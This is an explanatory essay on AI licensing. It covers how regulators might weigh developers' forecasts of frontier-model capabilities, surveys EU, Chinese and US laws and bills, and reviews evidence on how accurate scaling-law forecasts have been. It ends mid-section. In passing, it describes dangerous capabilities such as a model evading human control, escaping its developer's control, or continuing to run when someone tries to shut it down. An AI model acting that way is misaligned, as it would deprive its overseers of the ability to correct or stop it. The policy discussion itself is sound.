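# How far regulators should rely on developers' capability forecasts when licensing AI

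## What is a capability forecast, and where does it enter a licensing decision?

A capability forecast is a prediction, made before anyone can test an AI model, of what the model will be able to do and when, ideally with a probability. Such forecasts matter to any regulator that licenses AI because it has to make some decisions before the model exists. The applicant usually has the best information about how the model will turn out, but it also stands to gain from a favourable decision, so the regulator has to decide how far to trust the applicant's forecast.

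The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) define them as models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Their examples include letting a non-expert design and make a biological weapon, and evading human control. They deliberately chose "could" over "do" because many of the rules they propose have to apply before anyone knows what a given model can do, so the definition already involves a small prediction. Regulators have tended to base that prediction on the amount of computation used in training. The EU's AI Act, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes, presumes systemic risk once training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup>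 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). This measure is attractive because a developer can calculate it in advance, but it gives only a rough idea of which abilities the model will have.

### Three points at which a licence could apply

A licence here is a regulator's permission to train a model, use it internally or release it. A government could require the developer (the company that builds the model) to get one before any or all of these steps.

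A regulator deciding whether to license a training run can't test the model, because it hasn't been trained yet. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, explains that a new model starts out as random numbers with no abilities, and acquires them only by working through enormous amounts of data. The regulator therefore has to infer what the model will be able to do from the developer's plans and from the behaviour of older or smaller models. The main reason for deciding so early is the risk of theft. A finished model is in effect a file, and anyone who copies it gets the model's abilities, even if the developer never meant to release it. Anderljung and colleagues also point to precedents in American rules, which require a special certificate for experimental aircraft and government registration for most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

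Internal use often overlaps with training. Staff and hired testers work with a model well before the public does, and a developer may never intend to release some models. The developer can test a model during internal use, but some of the most informative tests are slow. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that large studies with human subjects, which measure how much a model helps people do harm, can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance from week to week. It suggests predicting a new version's result from cheaper benchmark scores and keeping the human trials for spot checks, which means the developer would still be relying on a forecast even though the model already exists.

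A regulator can ask for the most testing at release, but even then the tests will be incomplete because a general-purpose model can attempt more tasks than anyone could list. Results also depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. Users of early language models got markedly better answers just by asking for step-by-step reasoning, and customers also retrain models on their own data or connect them to new tools. People often discover unexpected capabilities only after deployment, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda for the field. A release licence therefore rests partly on a guess about what users will later get the model to do. The harm from a bad guess depends on how the model is released. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats publishing a model's weights (the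 file itself) and offering access through an API (customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines) as separate decision points. This makes sense because a developer can switch off an API but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

### Four statements that look alike

Suppose a developer applies for permission to train a model, and its application contains these four (invented) sentences:

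- A capability forecast: "We put at 15 per cent the chance that the new model will be able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen."
- An evaluation: "Our current model, with its safety training removed, completed 4 of the 20 tasks in our laboratory-planning test."
- An estimate of the risk of harm: "We put the chance that someone uses the new model to cause mass casualties in its first year below 1 in 100,000."
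- A promise about safeguards: "If the new model completes more than 10 of the 20 tasks, we will not release it until outside experts have tried to break its filters."

Evaluations, forecasts, risk estimates and promises go wrong in different ways, so a regulator has to check them differently. It can have someone repeat an evaluation. It can check a forecast once the model exists, although a single outcome reveals little about whether a forecast of 15 per cent was good. A risk estimate is harder to check because it depends on much more than capability, including who gets access, how well society defends itself, and what the Singapore Consensus calls propensity, the model's tendency to use an ability it has. The harm being estimated is also so rare that its occurrence or absence will hardly ever settle whether the estimate was good. A promise concerns the developer's own conduct, so the regulator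 can enforce it through inspection and penalties.

Applications will probably not distinguish capability forecasts from risk forecasts. A developer that writes "this model will pose no significant risk" might mean that the model will be weak, or that it will be strong but well guarded. If the model turns out to be more capable than forecast, the first claim is wrong, but the second may still be true.

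The most common slip is from evaluating current models to forecasting what later ones will do. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers' safety plans do this. The developer picks a precursor, a milder ability that it expects to appear before the dangerous one, tests its current models for it, and commits to stopping if they show it. This works only if the precursor does appear first, the testers elicit it properly, and there is enough additional training between the two abilities for someone to notice the warning. Barnett and Thiergart grant that some orderings look safe (basic programming will probably precede writing complicated code with hidden back doors), but argue that nobody could rigorously justify the general assumption. They also quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who called predicting an untrained model's capabilities "a fun guessing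 game" in 2023.

Developers can predict a model's loss, its overall error on its training task, before training starts. But regulators care about individual capabilities, which are harder to predict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that these can arrive in abrupt transitions, which break the extrapolation.

A usable forecast would meet the standards in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), under which forecasters state in advance when a capability will arrive, attach calibrated uncertainty, and report how much warning their method gives at a known rate of false alarms. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time, so around fourteen of twenty such forecasts should come true. Nobody can judge calibration from one application, because that takes a record of many forecasts.

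A forecast also needs to be about a definite event, such as a model reaching a capability threshold, which is a level of ability at which stricter rules apply. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), has a "High" threshold for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" one for capabilities that bring a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Words like "significantly" leave a lot of room for interpretation. The same assessment criticizes the fact that only a group inside OpenAI approves the threat models behind these thresholds. A regulator that adopted the thresholds unchanged would be letting the developer set them as well as predict whether its model will cross them.

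### Permission that rests on experiments

Most proposals for licensing AI borrow from the regulation of medicines. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) calls this system approval regulation, in which a regulator makes a firm test its product and uses the data to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step. This combination of testing and veto distinguishes it from the many laws that require tests without giving anyone a veto, and from the many licences that involve no experiment.

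At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a firm first tests a molecule on animals. If the agency permits trials in humans, phase I tests for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and phases II and III test for safety and benefit in patients. The firm then files a very large dossier, and the agency decides whether the firm may sell the drug. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for AI licensing, describes how this system began. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine that it had checked only for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. The following year, Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

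Carpenter and Ezell make a point about drug trials that bears directly on forecasts. The firm starts out knowing more about its drug than the agency does, but the agency watches the trials and sees the results on roughly the same schedule, so the firm's advantage shrinks as the evidence comes in. By the time of the decision, the firm's private opinion of the drug hardly matters. Even when the FDA accepts an early substitute for the outcome patients care about, such as tumour growth instead of survival, somebody has measured it in patients who took the drug.

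Frontier AI fits drug-style approval badly in several ways. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but anyone with suitable access can retrain an AI model or build software around it that changes what it can do, which makes it unclear what the regulator approved. Toxicologists know to check the liver and have statistics for interpreting what they find. Nobody has a comparable list of things to check for AI, and testers tend to probe scenarios they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Enforcement is also harder for AI because developers could train models unreported or abroad, and it is incomplete even for drugs. By one count that Carpenter and Ezell cite, firms owed 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of those obligations five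 years later. Unlike an abandoned drug, an unreleased model can also still cause harm, because it is worth stealing.

Carpenter and Ezell insist that none of this is an impossibility result, and they expect testing methods to improve. Better tests would narrow most of these gaps, but they would not help with a training licence, because the model does not exist yet. If the risks of theft and internal use justify a decision before training, the regulator has to make it without the experiments on which approval regulation depends. It has to rely instead on a capability forecast, which puts the developer's head start in writing.

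*Certified Safe* describes a licensing scheme based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft designs. It would cover any model whose developer plans to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute. The application must include "checkpoint capability estimates", which are predictions of how the model will score on tests at set points during training, with a tolerance range around each and arguments to support them. If the regulator cannot verify that the arguments are reasonable, it will probably refuse the application. If it accepts the arguments, the predicted capabilities determine the safety and security measures that the developer must have in place when training starts.

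The developer then tests the model at each checkpoint. If a result falls outside the forecast range, the developer must revise its later estimates, and if those now point to much stronger capabilities, it must also increase security. The regulator may halt the run in an extreme case, such as when a model matches the best in the world a third of the way through training. *Certified Safe* argues that developers would try to forecast accurately, because a forecast that is too high means paying for unnecessary security and one that is too low risks a pause.

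The two penalties look less balanced than that. The penalty for a high forecast is immediate and certain, while the penalty for a low one comes only if the checkpoint tests reveal the error, and the developer runs those tests. In the meantime, a model that exceeds its forecast spends some weeks under security chosen for a weaker model.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more gradual path to licensing. Developers would at first only notify the government of large training runs. Later they would submit a risk assessment with evidence of expected capabilities, and they might eventually need approval. The forecast matters more at each step, and the regulator would have a few years of notifications to learn from before it had to rely on a forecast.

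### Trusting the developer, or ignoring it

One reason to trust a developer's forecast is that the developer knows the most. It has the results of its earlier models, its unpublished research and its plans for data and training. Smith observes that expertise in machine learning is mainly in industry and universities, and that the US federal government lacks it. A regulator that ignores the forecast has to either rely on crude measures such as compute or assume the worst about every application. Carpenter and Ezell warn against assuming the worst, because being able to imagine a horrific outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

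The other simple answer is to ignore the developer's forecast because the developer has a stake in the decision. Under a scheme like the one in *Certified Safe*, a low forecast leads to lighter conditions, so the developer has a reason to understate capabilities. Ignoring the forecast removes that incentive and also protects against honest error, which may be the larger problem. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that forecasts of this kind had no track record, and they worried that there might be too few model generations to build one before dangerous models arrived.

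A regulator can rely on a forecast in part, though both answers treat belief as all or nothing. A reliance weight is a number from 0 to 1 for how much a decision follows the forecast rather than the worst case. At 0 the regulator protects against the worst case, as if the developer had told it nothing, and at 1 it acts as if the forecast were certain to come true. Suppose the forecast, if correct, would justify spending $20 million on security for a model, and the worst case would justify $100 million. With a reliance weight of 0.25, the regulator would require 0.25 × $20 million + 0.75 × $100 million, or $80 million. Some conditions can't be averaged this way. A regulator can't half-permit a training run, but it can permit a smaller one, or permit the run only up to the next checkpoint.

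The weight a regulator gives a forecast should depend on how much harm a mistake would do as well as on how good the forecaster is. Even a forecast from a developer with an excellent record might deserve little weight before training, when an error would leave a powerful model poorly guarded. The regulator could reasonably give the same developer's forecasts more weight when licensing release through an API, because it has test results to compare with the forecast and the developer can still withdraw the model.

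## Which laws and bills ask developers for forecasts, and what depends on the answer?

As of early December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires a licence for a frontier model, but several proposals in the US Congress would. The laws in force mostly make developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Hardly any of these rules require developers to predict what a model will be able to do, though one European code does.

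These legal tools set different defaults. Under a licensing law, a developer has to wait until the regulator agrees. If the government can only halt models, the developer can go ahead until an official finds a reason to stop it. Disclosure laws make the developer publish or file information, and audit laws require an outsider to check whether the developer follows its own plan. Where no law requires a licence before training, the developer acts on its own forecast, which the government may never see.

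China comes closest to licensing. Since 2023, a company whose generative AI service could sway public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator. In practice, this works much like approval. The process applies to services that are ready to launch and mainly covers the content they produce, so the regulator doesn't need a capability forecast.

The American position is less clear than the statutes suggest. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, describes a centre in the Commerce Department as the government's venue for voluntary testing of new models. But Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a new licensing bill as "in effect formalizing" the Trump administration's current approach. The administration has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire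 outside safety auditors. If developers treat official consent as necessary, they already face something like a licence, but no statute settles what evidence counts. LawAI, a legal research institute, raised a similar objection to an earlier federal action against an AI company, arguing that the government had improvised its legal authority and given the company no due process.

### The European Union

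The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity. A model falls in this category if it has "high impact capabilities". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The duty to notify can therefore apply before training has finished, or even started.

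Here developers predict computation, which they can estimate well. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, and by six. A developer planning to train 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would get 6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and would know it had to notify the Commission. The Commission learns little about the model's abilities from this estimate.

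A developer can avoid the extra duties by successfully arguing that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If it makes this argument before training ends, the argument has to rest at least partly on a capability forecast. The Act puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the model stays in the stricter category if the Commission finds the argument poorly supported. The Commission can also place a model in that category on its own initiative.

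The clearest demand for a capability forecast is in the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up for the Commission in 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives developers a recognized way to show compliance with the Act. Most large American developers signed at least this chapter, though Meta refused. Signatories sort risks into tiers, defined at least partly by capability, and describe the safeguards each tier would need. They must also estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached. They can give date ranges or probability distributions and draw on surveys and pooled forecasts, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties.

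This is nearly a capability forecast as the previous section defined it. It is weaker because the developer also defines the tiers and can give a range of dates so wide that it can hardly be wrong. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives the estimate as part of the developer's safety framework. The chapter sets no penalty for an inaccurate estimate. Required safeguards depend on the tier a model reaches, so the estimate matters mostly for preparation. Suppose a developer expects to reach a tier in eighteen months and needs a year to build the security for it, so it waits six months before starting. If the model reaches the tier in nine months instead, the developer has to hold it back for another nine or break its commitment.

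Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to restrict or recall a model. It would use these powers against a developer that broke its duties or supplied misleading information. An honest estimate that proved wrong would presumably not count as a breach or as misleading information.

### California, New York and Illinois

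Three American states have laws specifically for frontier models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison, groups their requirements under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law has applied since January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, it mainly requires each large developer to publish a plan describing how the company identifies, assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than fifty deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage. The plan must also cover independent assessments and the protection of unreleased model weights.

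Under California's law, a developer chooses its own capability thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them. It publishes a summary of its assessments when it releases the model, and regularly sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use. These requirements all concern existing models. The state can fine a developer for a false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Illinois's law and New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, broadly follow this pattern, in which the developer describes its own models and no official has to approve them.

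California once considered making coverage depend on a forecast. In May 2024 the state Senate passed a version of SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. It covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and also any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to match the performance of a 2024 model above that threshold. *Legal Considerations* explains that the second test was meant to keep the law current as developers learned to build capable models with less computation. To apply this test, a developer would have had to predict its model's performance. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the Assembly removed the test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", so developers would still have had to estimate cost, but not performance.

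### The FRONTIER Act

None of the bills now in Congress has passed either chamber, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers under a Republican president. In its survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects more frontier safety bills but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

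The FRONTIER Act is the most prominent of the bills with a full legal text. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Companies with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework much like California's. As in California, they would set their own risk thresholds and assess whether each model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk.

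One clause, read literally, does require a capability forecast. The framework must explain how the developer uses a third party to assess "the risk that such risk thresholds will be exceeded". But the bill doesn't require a date or a probability, specify when the third party must make this assessment, or attach any consequence to the result. The developer would publish the results of its assessments when it released the model, by which time people could test the model itself.

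Another clause resembles a licensing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file, and pays $10,000 a day if it does so anyway. But the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts, with nothing about the model, and the bill does not let officials reject it because a model looks dangerous.

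The largest companies, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organization. The bill requires a federal licence for these private assessors but not for the models they check. The assessor reports at least every six months on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. It must also report within seven days of determining that new capabilities have overturned an earlier finding. It can lose its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. A developer would face no penalty for an honest mistake in its release report, because the bill bars only knowingly false statements and exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

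The bill's strongest power is the emergency order, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order expires after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary makes a new finding, and the Secretary has to justify the order at a hearing. The government therefore needs evidence to stop training that a developer can start without a forecast. The best evidence at that stage might be the developer's own prediction, which the bill does not require.

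Trahan has since revised the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. It would override only weaker state laws, whereas the original would have displaced the three states' frontier laws. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The new disclosures could give the government earlier notice that capabilities were about to rise quickly, which would be useful even without a forecast of any particular model.

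### Proposals that require approval

Two newer proposals go further: the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the SAFE AI Act outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, and a discussion draft followed within about two weeks. Hashim and colleagues report that both acts, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would give the government power to block dangerous ones. They single out MONITOR as a full licensing regime, in which a developer needs approval before releasing a model. Its regulator could therefore rely mainly on tests of the finished model.

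The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal unveiled in 2025, relies on government testing. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would pay at least $1 million a day. Developers would have to take part in the testing programme to release a model, but they would not have to pass, so they could apparently release a model that did badly. The department would have a year to recommend permanent rules, which might include licensing.

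Under this bill, the government does the forecasting. It must test how likely a model is to cause incidents such as a loss of control. If the results suggest that artificial superintelligence is likely to arise, the department must draw up options for oversight, which could include nationalization. Developers supply material for these judgements, but nobody has to accept their predictions.

Representative Pramila Jayapal would license companies as well as models. Her National AI Charter Act is so far a framework without bill text. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would last ten years. High-risk systems would have to demonstrate their safety in isolated government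 facilities before release. Executives would sign quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury, but they would be attesting to the company's conduct, not predicting a model's abilities. No capability forecast could usefully cover ten years, so a charter decision would have to depend on whether the company is fit to build AI.

None of these proposals clearly sets up a licence for training, but *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by the campaign group ControlAI, does. It would require a licence to train any model using more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and separate licences for large computing facilities and for applications built on licensed models. An applicant for a training licence would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including how it would shut a system down. The proposal doesn't explicitly require a forecast, although such plans would be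 hard to judge without some idea of how capable the model would be.

A statement about capability would have a more direct effect under the application licence, because approval would be automatic for an application with no significant capability upgrade. The proposal does not specify who would determine that there is no such upgrade. If the regulator relied on the applicant's own statement, that statement would replace the review, even if it were too optimistic.

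Outright bans can also depend on forecasts. Crowell & Moring describe a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would bar the release of superintelligence, which it defines partly by abilities such as accelerating AI research and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. A ban on release can rely on tests of the finished system, but a ban on building it would require someone to predict which training runs would produce it. The bill avoids the need for such predictions by pausing all advanced development until a new federal agency exists.

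### What Anthropic has proposed

Developers have asked for regulation before. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank report, notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. This autumn Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, privately gave members of Congress a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, developers would test their models and report on them, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review the work. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

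The draft would not require developers to get a licence. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. That would be hard to prove for a model that nobody had trained yet.

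On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline whose requirements would apply earlier in a model's development. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that it includes mandatory risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, along with independent testing and government authority to block unsafe models. Evaluators embedded in the companies would have access similar to that of employees. The outline might also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors.

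A risk assessment before training has to include a capability forecast, explicit or not, so Amodei's outline is the most direct demand for forecasts among these American proposals. The outline is an early sketch from a company that the law would regulate, and it leaves open what would happen to a developer whose assessment was wrong. It also matters whether the government could refuse permission based on the assessment or would only receive a copy.

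### Who states the capability, and who checks it

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Who states the capability | Does the statement look forward? | Who checks | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act notice | In force | Developer, through compute | Yes, but about compute | Commission | Possible fines; Commission can classify the model itself |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary | Developer | Yes, the date of reaching a higher tier | AI Office | No set penalty for an honest miss |
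| California, New York and Illinois laws | Enacted; New York's applies from January 2027 | Developer | Not required | Mostly the developer, with some outside assessment | In California, fines for false statements but not for good-faith errors |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Pending; revision under way | Developer | One clause, on a third party's assessment | Auditors; licensed assessors for the largest developers | Fines for knowing falsehoods; emergency order if risk is imminent |
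| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Pending | Energy Department | Partly, by the government | Energy Department | No release without taking part in tests |
| National AI Charter | Framework only | Developer, through safety tests | Not required | Federal testers | Refusal of release; perjury for false certification |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | Developer | Not required | Registered evaluators | A judge can halt the model |

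Regulation already relies on developers' own judgments more than the table might suggest. In California, the developer itself determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, then chooses whether to release it. In the EU, a signatory's estimate of when it will reach the next tier influences how soon it prepares the safeguards.

The developer has the most say before training, when neither the EU nor any American state requires anyone else's agreement. A company planning a run judges for itself how capable the model will be and how securely to keep it, subject to any general duties that apply. In the previous section's terms, this is a reliance weight close to 1, because the public's protection depends on the developer's forecast, which the public usually never sees. A training licence would let a regulator choose a lower weight. It could also require the developer to put its forecast on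 record, so that others could compare it with the finished model.

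## How accurate have AI capability forecasts been?

Researchers can often predict a new model's overall error before they train it, and progress across the field has been steady enough to extrapolate. A licence would usually depend on a narrower forecast, such as whether one model will cross one capability threshold by a given date. Such forecasts have missed by wide margins in both directions. Developers may do better than outside forecasters because they know their own models, but outsiders have checked hardly any developer forecasts against results.

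### Predicting a model's overall error

To forecast a model's loss, its error in guessing the next token of a text, researchers train a series of small models, fit a curve to the results, and extend the curve to the size they plan to build. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the usual form of this curve, called a scaling law. With simpler letters, it is:

loss = E + A/N<sup>a</sup> + B/D<sup>b</sup>

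N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. The developer estimates the five constants from its small runs, then inserts the N and D of the planned model. If a and b are both 0.3, and the developer splits its compute optimally between model size and data, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to compute<sup>−0.15</sup>. Ten times the compute would then reduce that part by about 29 per cent.

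Scaling laws are easy to fit badly. Lourie and colleagues fitted a curve to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of 268 million. They varied how many combinations of training settings, such as the learning rate, they tried at each size. With 4 combinations, they could see no curve. With 64, the curve was clear but extrapolated poorly. It became accurate only with 256, and even then small errors grew as they extended it. The two most influential early studies of scaling laws had contradicted each other on whether to spend extra compute on larger models or on more data, and as a result developers trained several early models on too little text. A regulator shown a scaling law should therefore ask how thoroughly the developer tuned its small models.

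The best-known successful forecasts are OpenAI's for GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report, OpenAI said it had predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted GPT-4's performance on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, OpenAI extrapolated the average result across a thousandfold gap in compute and noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale. These forecasts were impressive, but OpenAI published them together with the outcomes, so outsiders can't tell whether it made others that failed.

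Developers have also changed how they improve models. Scaling laws of this kind describe pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that regulators lose much of their ability to predict capabilities when gains come instead from "reasoning", where a model spends more computation working through each problem. A curve with only N and D also omits most of what Barnett and Thiergart say a forecaster has to track, which is everything that raises capability, including changes in architecture, data quality and algorithms.

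### Why a smooth fall in loss can hide a jump in skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and very little of that text concerns specific skills such as growing a virus. A model could become much better at one such skill while its loss barely changed.

Some skills also require a model to get many steps right in a row. If a task has ten steps and the model succeeds at each one 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole task about 3 per cent of the time. The completion rate rises to about 11 per cent if the model's success rate per step is 80 per cent, 35 per cent if it is 90 per cent, and 60 per cent if it is 95 per cent. A tester who records only finished tasks therefore sees almost no successes and then a steep rise, even though the model has improved steadily at each step.

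Testers can get a smoother curve by giving credit for individual steps, which helps with forecasting. However, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) notes an argument that all-or-nothing measures often reflect real-world usefulness best. For example, a regulator worried about cyberattacks cares whether the attack works. Some jumps also remain whichever measure researchers choose, as Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) point out in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*.

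Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had compared models' loss with their scores. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, showed the smooth improvement that a simple scaling law needs. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to fit, or showed no trend. They also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and the trends differed on three. On one test of common-sense questions, scores rose and fell in one group's data but followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different model designs, question formats and numbers of answer choices. These findings come from two existing collections of fairly small models, and the three researchers acknowledge that better methods may make prediction more reliable.

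Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, are more optimistic. They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve popular benchmarks. They skipped loss altogether and fitted a curve directly from compute to accuracy:

−log(accuracy) = A/C<sup>α</sup>

Here C is training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They fitted the curve to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points. It was largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 points.

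These results don't really conflict. Krajewski and colleagues controlled the whole experiment, with one training recipe and consistent data, which is roughly the position of a developer forecasting its own next model. But they used at most about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations per run, some 250 times fewer than the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and fitted the curve only to models that beat random guessing by at least 5 points, because lower scores were too noisy. This exclusion is a serious problem for licensing. If no current model can do any part of a dangerous task, the developer has no scores to fit a curve to, and the first useful data point may come from the model that the regulator is worried about.

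### Predicting the best models

Broad measures of ability follow fairly steady trends. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used two such measures. One combined scores from several benchmarks into a single number, and the other was a rating from a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Among the leading models, a straight-line trend by release date accounted for more than 91 per cent of the variation in each measure.

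They then tried six ways of turning such trends into forecasts for particular benchmarks. They tested each method on a set of 38 models, using only the older models to predict the scores of newer ones and repeating the test with later cutoff dates. The best method had a typical error of about 8 percentage points for leading models. For their real forecasts, they chose a method with an error of 9.5 points because the data it needed were public for nearly all the models. Overall, predictions from release date were more accurate than predictions from training compute, which most laws use to decide which models to cover.

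An error of 9.5 points matters more when a forecast is close to a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 60 per cent on some test and errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 9.5 points. A model forecast to score 55 per cent then has about a 30 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, while a model forecast to score 40 per cent has about a 2 per cent chance. A regulator could therefore rely fairly heavily on a forecast that a model will fall far short of a threshold, and much less on a forecast that it will narrowly miss.

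Forecast errors can be larger than a bell curve implies. Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by January 2026 the best systems would score 87 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether systems can fix real software faults, and 66 per cent on Cybench, which uses tasks from professional hacking competitions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best scores at the end of 2025 were 80.9 and 82 per cent respectively. The forecast was 6 points too high for ordinary programming and 16 points too low for hacking, which would worry a licensing regulator more.

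The same study also shows how much a forecast depends on elicitation, meaning how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of SWE-bench Verified with the study's own simple tools and 62 per cent with the best public tools. A forecast that doesn't specify the level of elicitation could therefore be off by nearly 30 points, even for the same model.

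### Errors in both directions

Epoch AI analysed an AI Digest survey in which 421 people made predictions about 2025. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were good, except for Cybench. Most respondents had some experience in AI, many were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

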